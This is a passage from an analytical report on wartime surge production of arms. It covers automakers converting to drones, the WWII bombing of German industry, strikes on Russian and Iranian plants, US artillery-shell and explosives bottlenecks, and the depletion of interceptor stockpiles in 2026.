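Car plants still depend on stable designs, as Willow Run did. Urbanski points out that carmakers tool up for models that last several years, far longer than a Ukrainian drone design. Renault's changes may make this problem worse. Euronext reports that Toutatis is moving from 3D printing to injection moulding, and a printer can make a new shape from a new file, while a moulding machine needs a new mould. Feldmann and Keselman propose keeping the hardware fixed and updating the software, which would work for a new targeting program but not for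 a change of motor or radio.

### What firms had delivered by November 2026

General Motors delivered its first interceptor housings on 28 August 2026, 22 days after signing the contract, according to Military Times' *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* (2026). Lockheed says such parts usually take months or years. But the two firms had announced their partnership in June, so they may have done some of the preparation before signing the contract. One early batch is also not enough to estimate how many housings GM could make each month.

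In Germany, the car-parts maker Jopp, which was losing a contract for Porsche gearshift parts, has begun building reconnaissance drones for the defence firm Highcat. It can build up to 1,000 a month, according to UA.News' *Jopp can produce 1,000 drones per month*, but actual deliveries may be lower.

Renault has moved more slowly than it planned. In January 2026 it expected to deliver the first ten Chorus drones by the middle of the year and later to build up to 600 a month. By June the partners were promising one demonstrator by the end of the year, and in October Renault was still waiting for orders and for its drone lines to start. It hopes to make 1,000 Toutatis a month from 2027, but France has no firm plans to buy large numbers. The possible ten-year Chorus contract, worth €1 billion, would pay for about 10,000 drones at the DGA's price, which Renault would finish in 17 months at 600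 a month.

Most of the other European projects are still plans. Volkswagen will stop making cars at its Osnabrück plant in summer 2027, and the site may then make air-defence components for the Israeli firm Rafael, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Volkswagen plant to be converted for Israeli defense group*. Schaeffler plans to make strike and interceptor drones for the French firm Delair, and Valeo expects to supply drone motors from 2027. In Canada, Stellantis has signed a memorandum to sell its idle Brampton car plant to Roshel, which makes armoured vehicles.

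Ukraine expanded drone production without waiting for its car industry to convert. ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* describes how the country turned its civilian technology sector to assembling drones, and much of that work began in small workshops. In China, the clearest evidence concerns electronics and robotics firms. Urbanski cites a study of the incentives, certifications and purchasing platforms that turn such companies, including the robot maker Unitree, into army suppliers. It is much less clear how much they have delivered.

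The United States is still trying to persuade its carmakers to make drone parts. By mid-2026 the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems it had ordered under its drone programme, by Urbanski's count. In November the Pentagon was discussing drone parts with GM, Ford and the supplier Magna, and GM was considering making motors, according to NDTV Profit's *Detroit Goes To War?*. Nobody had signed an agreement. Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Reportedly Taps GM, Ford To Strengthen Drone Production* reports that some executives fear losses on small, expendable drones. Ford did not have to worry about demand for the bombers it built at Willow Run. Feldmann and Keselman write that the government promised to buy every bomber if the plant could build one an hour, and by 1942 Ford could not have gone back to making cars.

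## Bombing arms factories, from 1943 to the present

An arms factory adds to a state's strength only while it runs, and an enemy with long-range weapons can try to stop it. Allied air forces dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe during the Second World War, and in November 1944 the US Secretary of War appointed a team of civilians and officers to measure the results. The team inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, seized production records and questioned Speer and other surviving leaders. Its report, *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), found that some industries recovered from heavy raids within weeks, but the oil industry never did.

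### Ball bearings, aircraft and oil

In 1943 plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which almost every engine and vehicle needs. On 17 August, 200 American B-17 bombers attacked them and 36 did not return. The raid destroyed or damaged 663 machines at one firm, Kugelfischer, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and the firm's monthly output of balls fell from 140 tons in July to 50 tons in September.

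The Americans lost another 60 aircraft in a second raid, by 228 bombers, on 14 October. Only 143 of the 1,122 high-explosive bombs landed inside the factory grounds, and they damaged about 10 percent of the machines. Allied analysts nevertheless estimated that the raid had destroyed more than half of Germany's capacity to make bearings, and the head of the US Army Air Forces told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." The bombers did not return for four months, partly because of that optimism and partly because the Americans had lost 148 bombers in six days and had no fighters that could escort them that far.

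During the pause in the bombing, German engineers redesigned equipment to take simpler bearings, officials looked for more bearings in Sweden and Switzerland, and arms firms drew on large stocks. Bearing output began to rise in November 1943 but did not regain its old level until the autumn of 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production, but its experts thought the shortage might have become critical if the bombers had returned promptly.

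The attack on aircraft plants had a similar result. In the second half of 1943, monthly deliveries of the Messerschmitt 109, Germany's standard single-engined fighter, fell from 725 to 357. Bombing caused only part of the fall. Firms were also moving production to smaller sites, and bad weather delayed test flights. The heaviest attacks came in the last week of February 1944, when the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants and the Americans lost 226 heavy bombers. In March, the German air force accepted more aircraft than it had in January.

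The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) gives three reasons for the recovery. Bombs flattened buildings, but workers could dig most of the machine tools out of the rubble and use them again. Before 1943 the industry had used less than half its capacity, mostly on a single shift, so it could make up losses by working longer. The expansion begun in 1943 was also about to raise output.

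The raids did far more damage to the German air force than to its suppliers. American escort fighters now had the range to reach the targets and orders to attack German fighters at every opportunity. German generals said they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings in June 1944. Aircraft output kept rising until September, but only a minority of the new fighters appeared in combat, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey could not establish what had happened to the rest. Some may have sat on airfields without fuel or pilots, Allied aircraft may have destroyed others before they reached a squadron, and German officials may have inflated the production figures.

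Bombing had a different effect on oil production. Thirteen main synthetic plants, which made fuel from coal, supplied nearly all of Germany's aviation petrol. American bombers first attacked them on 12 May 1944. The synthetic plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

These plants also recovered quickly at first. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again ten days after the first raid. But the bombers kept coming back, and each recovery was weaker than the last. Leuna reached 75 percent of capacity in early July, 53 percent on 19 July and 35 percent on 27 July, then stood idle from the end of July until mid-October. Over the year, the Allies dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on the plant in 22 attacks, which held it to an average of 9 percent of capacity. That was one and a half times the tonnage they dropped on the whole bearing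 industry.

Germany assigned as many as 350,000 workers to repairing, dispersing and burying its oil plants, but the plants were too large and complex to split easily into small units. The armed forces had no other fuel to turn to and used up their stocks in about six months. The air force had to cut pilot training, and early in 1945 the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks at the Vistula that had run out of petrol. The same plants supplied most of the nitrogen and much of the methanol for explosives, and by the end of the war German factories were filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

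### The dispute over how much bombing held back output

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had little effect on German arms output, which kept rising. In the ten cities it studied closely, production recovered within a few weeks, largely because most factories were on the outskirts.

Tooze disagrees about the Ruhr, the industrial region that held 69 percent of Germany's prewar steel capacity. He argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that British raids there in spring and summer 1943 disrupted supplies of steel and parts so badly that arms output stopped growing until early 1944. German records partly support him, showing that steel output in the Ruhr fell by about 10 percent during the raids and did not fully recover that year. That loss seems too small to stop growth across the whole arms industry, so his argument depends heavily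 on the shortage of parts.

The growth in Harrison's annual totals for 1943 does not refute Tooze, because output can rise over a whole year even if it stops growing for several months. It is harder to estimate how much Germany would have made without any bombing. For aircraft, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the raids and the dispersal they forced reduced German production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000. On that estimate, bombing cut potential aircraft output by about a quarter.

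The figure may be too high, because Survey officials compared what the plants could have made with what they did make, and the labour shortage also kept plants below capacity. Still, a quarter is a large loss for an industry whose output was rising, which helps explain how both sides can cite the same production figures as evidence.

### Ukrainian strikes on Russian industry

Ukraine faces a similar problem with much smaller weapons. Russia assembles its versions of the Shahed drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,200 kilometres from Ukrainian positions. Ukrainian drones first hit the zone in April 2024, when Russia planned to make 6,000 Shaheds a year there, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones target Shahed UAV factory in Russia's Tatarstan* (2025). The regional leader said an attack in June 2025 killed one worker and injured 13, but the fire he described was at a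 car factory (Tyshchenko, *Drone attack reported on Shahed UAV production site in Russia's Tatarstan*, 2025).

Ukraine has not stopped the plant's growth. UNIAN's *Ціль номер один в Росії наразі не по зубах Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of an August 2026 article in The i Paper, reports that the site has grown from two buildings in 2021 to about 116 and makes 170 to 190 drones a day, roughly ten times the original plan. The same article quotes Marc DeVore of the University of St Andrews, who explains that workers make the drones in many separate fibreglass moulds. The plant therefore has few critical machines whose loss would halt production, and Ukraine would have to strike it regularly.

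Repeated strikes are also becoming harder. Russia had 33 air-defence positions around Alabuga by October 2026, up from 19 in February, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou*. UNN's *Russia has surrounded the Shahed factory in Tatarstan with powerful air defenses* reports that Russia is building an estimated 42,000 square metres of underground workshops and that the last strike with documented damage was in June 2025.

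Ukraine has had more success reaching the firms that supply Russia's missile makers. It hit the Energia battery plant at Yelets in May and July 2025 and again in January 2026. Its General Staff claimed that the July strike temporarily halted production (Fenbert, 2026, *Russian missile parts factory in flames after Ukrainian drone attack, media report*). By late October 2026, Ukraine had attacked at least six of Russia's dozen or so large synthetic-rubber producers, some of which make ingredients for solid rocket fuel, according to The Insider's *Explosions heard near rocket fuel plant and Rosatom CHP plant* (2026).

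Some of these plants now face repeated attacks, as Leuna did. Ukrainian drones struck Tolyattikauchuk in June, September and October 2026 and then again, according to UA.News' *Drones attacked a Russian manufacturer of rocket fuel components for ballistic missiles*. The October strike damaged a pipeline and two butyl-rubber units. But a list of damaged equipment is weak evidence of lost output, as the Allies' mistake over Schweinfurt showed, and it is unclear how much the strikes have reduced Russia's production of rocket fuel.

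Russia has attacked Ukrainian arms makers too, but the loss of any one small drone workshop removes only a small part of national output.

### American and Israeli strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's missile industry in October 2024 and June 2025, and joined the United States in a much larger campaign that began on 28 February 2026. *Israeli defense officials ‘shocked’ by speed of Iran's military recovery* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Jerusalem Post account of how accurate the Israeli military's forecasts were. The last entry in the table comes from a Western intelligence assessment reported by Bloomberg and summarised in Outlook India's *Iran Missile Production*.

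| Strikes | Missile and arms-industry targets hit | Israeli expectation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20 | Production delayed by at least a year | High-speed production again by early 2025 |
| June 2025 | About 100 | Slower rebuilding than occurred | Estimated arsenal grew from 1,300 to 2,500 missiles by February 2026 |
| February–April 2026 | More than 2,600 | Industry set back by years | About 50 missiles a month by November 2026, half the prewar capacity |

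Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, told Congress in May that the campaign had destroyed 90 percent of Iran's defence industrial base and that Iran could not rebuild for years. That week, other US officials told CNN that Iran had already restarted some drone production and might restore its full capacity for drone attacks within six months, according to Business Standard's *Iran rebuilding drone, missile facilities faster than expected*.

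The claims can differ so widely because assembling missiles is much easier than making their parts. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, counts more than 40 ballistic-missile sites, almost 20 cruise-missile sites and more than 20 drone sites among the targets of 2024–2026. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that the strikes concentrated on bottlenecks such as guidance, propulsion and warheads, and that Iran has been assembling missiles from parts it had stored underground. It finds little evidence that Iran has begun to repair the bombed factories.

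A US official estimated that Iran had parts for at least a couple hundred missiles, according to Mint's *Iran Is Producing Ballistic Missiles Again*. At 50 missiles a month, parts for 200 missiles would last four months. If Iran keeps up that rate well into 2027, either its store of parts was much larger or its factories are making new parts.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1,300 to 2,500 missiles in eight months implies that Iran was adding 150 a month before the 2026 war, while the Western assessment implies a capacity of about 100. Iran may have been assembling stored parts then as well, or one of the estimates may be wrong. "Half of prewar capacity" is therefore a rough figure, and it measures the output of finished missiles more than the industry that makes them.

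### What would change in an automated factory

A factory that runs almost without people would avoid some of the losses that bombing caused in Germany. German steelmakers had to record why they lost production, and in 1943 they lost more to air-raid alerts than to physical damage from the raids. Robots could work through an alert. They would also need no housing, whereas Alabuga has 67 residential buildings for about 20,000 workers.

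But automation would weaken several of the defences that protected German industry. Heavy machine tools survived the collapse of a building, but fire destroyed their motors and control equipment. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that this made incendiary bombs more effective than the same weight of high explosive. An automated plant would contain far more motors, sensors and controllers than those factories did. Its recovery would depend on spares and on whether another supplier could replace what had burned.

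Unused shifts had also helped German firms recover from bombing. An automated factory could run day and night from the start, so it would produce more in peacetime but have no unused shifts to make up for bomb damage. Its owners could keep spare capacity only by buying extra machines.

Repair would also be difficult. Restarting Leuna after the first raid took several thousand people. A factory without a workforce would have to bring in repair crews or use robots that can clear rubble and rewire a damaged building, which is much less predictable work than assembly.

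Electricity supply would remain a common weakness of arms factories. The Allies never attacked Germany's electricity system systematically, because they believed that its grid could switch power between regions. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that they were wrong. It calculated that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity. Bombing cut Ruhr steel output by 80 percent in the second half of 1944, mainly by damaging electricity, gas, water and transport, and much less by damaging furnaces.

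Unlike the German factories, a robot factory may depend on data links. If a distant data centre controls the robots, cutting the connection could stop an undamaged plant. Keeping the computers on site removes that risk but exposes them to the same bombing as the machines.

### One large plant or many small ones

Germany dispersed its aircraft plants on a large scale. The US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed about half of the 18,000 aircraft lost from production to the disruption of moving plants and the inefficiency of running them at scattered sites. Even so, its officials thought Germany would probably have lost at least as many if it had left the industry concentrated.

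The learning curve gives a rough idea of the cost of splitting up production. Suppose a government divides production equally among 16 workshops that learn separately. Each workshop builds a sixteenth of the total, so it completes four fewer doublings of output than a single plant would. If cost halves every two doublings, the last drone from each workshop costs four times as much as the last one from the single plant. If cost halves every ten doublings, it costs about a third more. Robots could narrow the gap, because a program improved in one workshop would run on identical machines in the others.

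One large plant is easier to defend than many small ones. If Russia divided its 33 air-defence positions around Alabuga among 16 sites, each site would have only about two. But small sites are harder to find, and Allied intelligence deteriorated after German aircraft firms dispersed. Analysts predicted that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but Germany reported building 39,807. An attacker who found every workshop would still have to bomb each one as often as the Allies bombed Leuna.

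The better arrangement therefore depends on the product. Drone assembly, which needs moulds and hand tools, is easy to split among several sites, but a synthetic fuel plant is not. The Survey thought that the Allies should have bombed earlier stages of aircraft production, namely crankshaft forges, propeller-blade makers and the few foundries that could cast parts for jet engines. Dispersing final assembly does not protect these suppliers.

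Small workshops also need trucks and trains to bring their parts together. In August 1944, German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week. After months of attacks on yards, bridges and canals, they loaded 214,000 in the first days of March 1945. Dispersed aircraft plants that bombers had never hit could no longer get engines or finished sections. Germany had begun moving production underground, as Russia and Iran are doing now, but parts still had to reach the tunnels by rail.

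## Artillery shells and explosives for the war in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine soon needed far more artillery shells than its allies' factories could make. Its Western guns fire 155 mm shells, NATO's standard heavy artillery round, and the United States has given it more than three million of them. The Pentagon planned to raise American output about sevenfold, to 100,000 shells a month, to refill its own stocks and keep supplying its allies.

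The American effort to make more shells is a fair test of surge production because the shell is an unguided type that dates from the Second World War, Congress paid for new factories, and no enemy bombed them. Four years after the invasion, American factories had reached about a third of the goal.

### Four years of missed dates

American factories made about 14,000 shells a month when the war began. In 2023 they doubled that to more than 28,000, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and the Army expected 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a February 2024 plan to make 75,000 a month by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025.

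In June 2025, U.S. factories were making 40,000 shells a month, and the Army still expected to miss its October production target by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). In July, the Army moved the target date to mid-2026. Output had by then been 40,000 a month for almost a year, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025).

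The inspector general of the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (DoW), examined the programme in *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). Altman (2026) quotes the findings at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. In March 2026, five months after the deadline, the factories were making 36,000 complete rounds a month. In July, the Army confirmed that the rate was the same and expected it to reach 71,000 by September, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026).

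US output of 155 mm shells has risen about 2.6-fold since 2022. *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* (Urbaniak 2025), an Army press release, claims that output had nearly quadrupled, but neither of the output figures, 36,000 and 40,000 shells, supports that. The Army spent $4.5 billion to make the shells between February 2022 and September 2025, Vandiver (2026) reports in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. Soviet tank output grew much faster in 1940–1942, but this required sacrifices from civilians that the United States did not ask of its own citizens.

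### Shells made and shells fired

At one point in the war, gunners in Ukraine were firing 3,000 NATO-standard 155 mm rounds a day, according to a headline from The War Zone. That is about 90,000 a month. At that rate, a month of American output would have lasted less than five days at the start of the war and twelve days in March 2026.

Stockpiles covered much of the difference. Gifts to Ukraine, training, testing and foreign sales reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million rounds. Factories would need more than eight years to replace them at 36,000 a month, or about three years at 100,000 a month, even if the Army fired and sold nothing in the meantime.

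France started from a lower base. It made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). A year's output would last 20 days at 3,000 rounds a day. The government wants 150,000 a year by 2029 and is helping the manufacturer KNDS pay for a new explosive-filling installation and two more machining units. But Forges de Tarbes, the only French firm that can make the hollow steel bodies, went into receivership on 26 October 2026, and the government is talking to four companies that might take it over. If no buyer is found, the new installation might have to rely on imported bodies.

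Estonian intelligence estimated that Russia could produce about 3.4 million artillery shells in 2025, according to Báo Lâm Đồng's *Mỹ chi 533 triệu USD xây nhà máy đạn pháo 155mm*, a Vietnamese newspaper article. That is about 283,000 a month, seven times the American rate that year and more than the 267,000 a month that the article gives as a target for all of NATO. These comparisons are rough, because the estimate comes from a neighbour wary of Russia and may include calibres smaller than 155 mm. Russia also receives shells from North Korea, so its army can fire more than the country produces.

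Despite this advantage, Russia had not won the war by late 2026. That counts against the strong claim about output, though not heavily. Drones have taken over much of the killing, and CBS News reports that they have also eased the demand for shells. This shift points to a different problem for any state that relies on surge production. The United States set its shell goal early in the war, and four years later the fighting had changed while the goal was still far off.

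### Which stage sets the pace

A complete round comes from several factories. One forges hot steel into a hollow body and machines it to size. Another fills the body with explosive, assembles the shell and packs it. Others make the propelling charge that drives the shell out of the gun, the primer that ignites the charge, and the fuze that sets off the explosive. Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*, a Polish account of the American programme, stresses that the parts often come from separate plants. The slowest stage therefore limits the total:

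complete rounds per month = the smallest of (bodies, fillings, propelling charges, primers, fuzes)

Doubling the capacity of any other stage adds nothing.

American officials have disagreed about which stage of production limits shell output. In May 2024 an Army official told the defence publisher Janes that production of explosives and propellants was slow to start up (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). In 2025 an Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials (Defense Daily, *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*). In 2026 the inspector general concluded that the steel shell bodies were limiting output. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

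| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Made per month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

These figures only partly support the inspector general. The plants made about 46,000 bodies a month, but the Army got only 36,000 complete rounds. The other 10,000 may have been in transit between plants, failed inspection or gone to other customers. A later production stage may also have limited output. Báo Lâm Đồng reports that propelling charges were available for only 36,000 of 40,000 bodies, but its total for bodies does not match the plant figures. Bodies were clearly the largest shortage, but the Army might not have got its 100,000 rounds even if every plant had met its target.

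### The automated plant at Mesquite

More than half of the shortage of shell bodies came from one new factory, which the Army had presented as a showcase for automation. In November 2022 the Army chose General Dynamics, one of the largest American arms makers, to set up three production lines there, in Mesquite, near Dallas. It awarded the work without competition, under the company's existing contract to run the Scranton plant.

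Shell bodies should suit robots well because they are heavy, hot and identical, and their design changes far less often than a drone's. But General Dynamics bought a new process for its Mesquite plant rather than just adding robots to the forging method it used at Scranton. In this process, from the Turkish firm Repkon, machines spin and roll the steel into shape. The equipment had been meant for an older shell, the M107, and the Mesquite plant had to make the longer, heavier M795 from a different steel. Army officials knew that nobody had proved the equipment to American specifications, but they accepted the risk because it was available and they expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines. According to Báo Lâm Đồng, neither the Army nor the company had inspected a complete line abroad before ordering three.

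*Fiasco in the Factory* (Coburn, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, drew on photographs, videos and interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company and the government. It reports that robot arms carrying steel heated to 1,800 degrees Fahrenheit became soaked in oil and caught fire, and one fire put a robot out of action for a week. Arms also swung into calibrated equipment or dropped blocks of steel, and the machine meant to stretch the steel often cracked it. A Slovene summary of the investigation, *Pol milijarde dolarjev, a niti ene granate*, adds that conveyors broke down, automated carts got lost and safety barriers failed to stop machines when workers came near. The building had weak foundations and flooded in heavy rain, and temperatures at some workstations reached 60°C.

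The company missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and in August 2025 the Army halted work on two of its three lines. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, Mesquite had not made an acceptable shell body. Ford finished its first bomber at Willow Run in less than half that time. The inspector general puts the Army's spending on Mesquite at $469 million, while Coburn counts $533 million in payments to General Dynamics.

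Mesquite is weaker evidence against robots than the fires suggest. The steel cracked because the forming process was unproven, and it would have been useless even if people had carried it between machines. A better building would have exposed the electronics to less heat. But several of the failures were in the robots themselves, and the automated lines gave the company more things to fix at once. The Scranton plant, which uses dated machinery in buildings more than a century old, made 15,000 shell bodies a month while Mesquite made none, though trouble upgrading its equipment kept Scranton far below its own target. Mesquite could not begin to improve with production experience until it had made one acceptable body.

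General Dynamics now plans to spend $200 million of its own money to replace Repkon's equipment with machinery from Deterrence Defense, a Californian firm, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites. The Army intends to keep two lines, making 20,000 bodies a month, mostly for allied buyers, and to get another 9,000 a month from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028. With 71,000 from the three older plants, the monthly total would be 100,000. That plan would meet the goal more than three years late, and it still depends on a plant that has yet to make a usable part. The inspector general noted that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would start producing.

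### Filling, fuzes and gun barrels

The Army has had more success with the plants that fill shells. It awarded a $44.9 million contract for a new plant in Camden, Arkansas, which opened in April 2025. Another in Parsons, Kansas, should fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. With a modernised plant in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027.

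Altman concludes from this that the Army will pass its 100,000 goal by then, but that would require the supply of shell bodies to grow as fast as filling capacity. Under the Army's own plan, the forges would deliver at most 91,000 bodies a month until the extra suppliers opened in 2028, so more than a third of the new filling capacity would go unused.

The case for robots is stronger in filling shells than in forging them, because robots can keep people away from explosives. In August 2025 the Army ordered a $635 million complex with integrated control systems for the Iowa plant, according to *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025). Báo Lâm Đồng gives its completion date as 2029. Such a plant could run longer shifts with fewer people at risk, but it would not increase the output of complete rounds while shell bodies remained scarce.

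Problems with fuzes or testing can delay a munition even when a factory can assemble it. A recent example is the M1147, a 120 mm tank shell with a programmable fuze. By July 2026 the US Army had received 180 of the 11,947 rounds it had ordered, according to UA.News' *US Army received 1.5% of planned M1147 tank rounds*. Deliveries were due to start in 2021 but began in 2024. The inspector general's partly classified report has a section on the fuze's failure to meet reliability requirements. A robot could build such a fuze more consistently than a tired worker, but it could not correct a faulty design, and the Army would still have to fire enough rounds to learn whether the fuze worked.

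Guns also wear out. The US Army makes large gun barrels at a single plant, Watervliet Arsenal in New York. According to a 2024 budget document described in Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026), Ukraine's use of one type of American howitzer created a demand for more than 30 barrels a month. In October 2026 the Army was looking for firms that could each make up to 10 a month within three years. Forging, boring and coating a steel tube up to 30 feet long takes large specialised machines, so the Army needs more of them before extra robots would help much.

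### Explosives and propellants

The explosives and propellants inside munitions, called energetics, come from chemical plants, which have different limits from machine shops. The United States stopped making TNT, the usual filling for shells, in the 1980s and has relied on imports. The Army requires firms that fill M795 shells to supply their own TNT, according to a notice copied on Govly, a site that tracks government contracts.

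The United States depends on foreign suppliers for more than TNT. A September 2025 Army report identified three energetic compounds for which the country needs foreign suppliers (Minadeo 2025, *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain*). Congress had demanded the report after finding the Army "unable to articulate maximum production capacity" of its own ammunition plants. Without that figure, the Army could not know how much it could increase production before the chemicals ran short.

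Propelling charges depend on another chemical, nitrocellulose, which manufacturers make from cotton or wood pulp. A shortage of suitable cotton can therefore limit the supply of shells, even if forges produce enough shell bodies. A manufacturer can switch to another fibre, but the army buying the propellant must first check that it still drives shells with the same force.

If a shell holds about ten kilograms of explosive, 100,000 shells a month would take roughly 12,000 tonnes a year. Feldmann and Keselman's billion drones would need a million tonnes, more than 80 times as much. China's chemical industry is much larger than America's, but it would have to supply that explosive on top of what Chinese shells and missiles need.

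Robots would relieve the shortage of explosives less than the shortage of shell bodies. Much of the work in a chemical plant happens inside vessels and pipes, so replacing the remaining operators would add little capacity. Output grows mainly when a firm builds another plant. The firm needs a large site, because safety rules require explosives buildings to stand far enough apart that a blast in one does not set off the next. It also needs permits and customers who will test the new product before they put it in a shell. An explosion can close a plant for months, and because few plants operate, the others may not be able to make up the loss.

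Robots could make accidents less deadly by replacing the people near the explosives. If regulators accepted that an unmanned building needed less space around it, automation might let firms put more capacity on the same land. But a blast could still destroy neighbouring buildings, so the gain in capacity would be limited. Governments could shorten the permit process, at some risk to people nearby, and would probably do so in a major war.

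### Solid rocket motors

Most tactical missiles are powered by solid rocket motors, which are casings filled with propellant. The motors need ammonium perchlorate, a chemical that shells do not, but they have a similar shortage of suppliers. SpaceNews' *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck* describes a study that found nearly every major American missile programme depends on these motors, so problems with the motors or their ingredients can delay several missiles at once. Raytheon, which buys motors, and Ursa Major and X-Bow, which make them, sponsored the study and would gain from government spending on the industry. Loidolt (2025), who wrote *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* for the National Defense University and does not have that interest, similarly finds that mergers over several decades have left missile makers with few motor suppliers.

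L3Harris has added capacity by opening a plant in Camden, Arkansas, that makes motors for GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket. The company says the plant can produce a motor every nine minutes, according to Defense Daily's *L3Harris Cuts Ribbon On New Rocket Motor Facility To Support GMLRS*. That would be about 14,000 a year on one eight-hour shift, five days a week, or 58,000 if the plant never stopped. Mesquite is a reason to wait for deliveries before believing the company's figure. Northrop Grumman has also become a second supplier of motors for the PAC-3 interceptor, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. The article still describes motors as the biggest constraint on missile output.

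A second supplier protects against stoppages in a way that robots could not. If the only plant that makes a part stops, a faster assembly line further down the chain has nothing to assemble. Loidolt cites a study of 35 important munitions, which found that 98 percent of the critical components from lower-level suppliers had only one source.

### Orders before the war

Loidolt mainly argues that the orders a government places before a crisis raise output more than the money it spends once the crisis has begun. He compared four American missiles that went to Ukraine. The Army had not bought the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, for 18 years. Congress paid for replacements in May 2022, and officials placed an order within 20 days. But some parts of the seeker were no longer on the market, most of the workers who assembled the missile by hand had retired, and motors were scarce.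 The Army did not expect the new missiles until at least mid-2026. By contrast, output of the PAC-3 interceptor, which the Army had been buying steadily, doubled between 2022 and 2024.

The sample is only four missiles, and Loidolt acknowledges that he did not choose them at random. The missiles that the Army kept buying may also have been the ones whose production was easiest to expand. Still, the Stinger's four-year delay is hard to blame on slow spending, since the money arrived almost at once.

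Automation could help with part of this problem. Workers take their skills with them when they retire, but a company can store a robot's program and run it again years later. The machine still needs maintenance while it stands idle, and the program is of little use once engineers have to redesign a part because its supplier stopped making it. Someone would have to pay to keep the line ready. Contractors at four of the Army's five government-owned ammunition plants told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that they had little incentive to invest because they could not earn the money back during their contracts, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* report. A robot line costs more up front than a crew hired for a few years, so these contracts could discourage automation most of all.

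The Pentagon has begun to offer longer contracts for missiles. But Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* that auditors found in November 2026 that it still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need. A company deciding whether to build an explosives plant or automate a forge must therefore guess how many shells the government will want in ten years, and drones have made that harder to predict.

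## Missile stockpiles and the Iran war of 2026

Armies can fire cheap shells for years, but interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming missiles, aircraft or drones, cost too much and take too long to build to be fired for that long. The United States fired several years' supply of them in the first weeks of the war with Iran. Iran fired back at American bases and the Gulf states with ballistic missiles and drones. The first campaign lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April. Fighting later resumed at a lower intensity.

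American forces relied mainly on two ground-launched interceptors to defend against ballistic missiles. The Patriot can also shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) works only against ballistic missiles but reaches farther and higher.

### How far American stocks fell

The Pentagon keeps its inventories secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS have published the most detailed estimates, and the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production* included their July update.

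| Interceptor | Before the war | April ceasefire | Late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

By late July about two-thirds of the Patriots were gone. The THAAD stock had stopped falling because new missiles were arriving.

Cancian and Park based their estimates in CSIS's *Last Rounds?* on budget documents, which show how many missiles the armed forces bought and when each batch was due. They counted everything delivered since fiscal year 2005, assuming that a missile lasts 20 years. They then subtracted 5 percent for training and testing, as well as the missiles that American forces had fired in earlier campaigns or sent to Ukraine. To estimate how many missiles were used against Iran, they combined Pentagon statements with data from Gulf governments, the list of American units in the region and past firing patterns. Their Patriot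 count leaves out up to 400 missiles of an older type.

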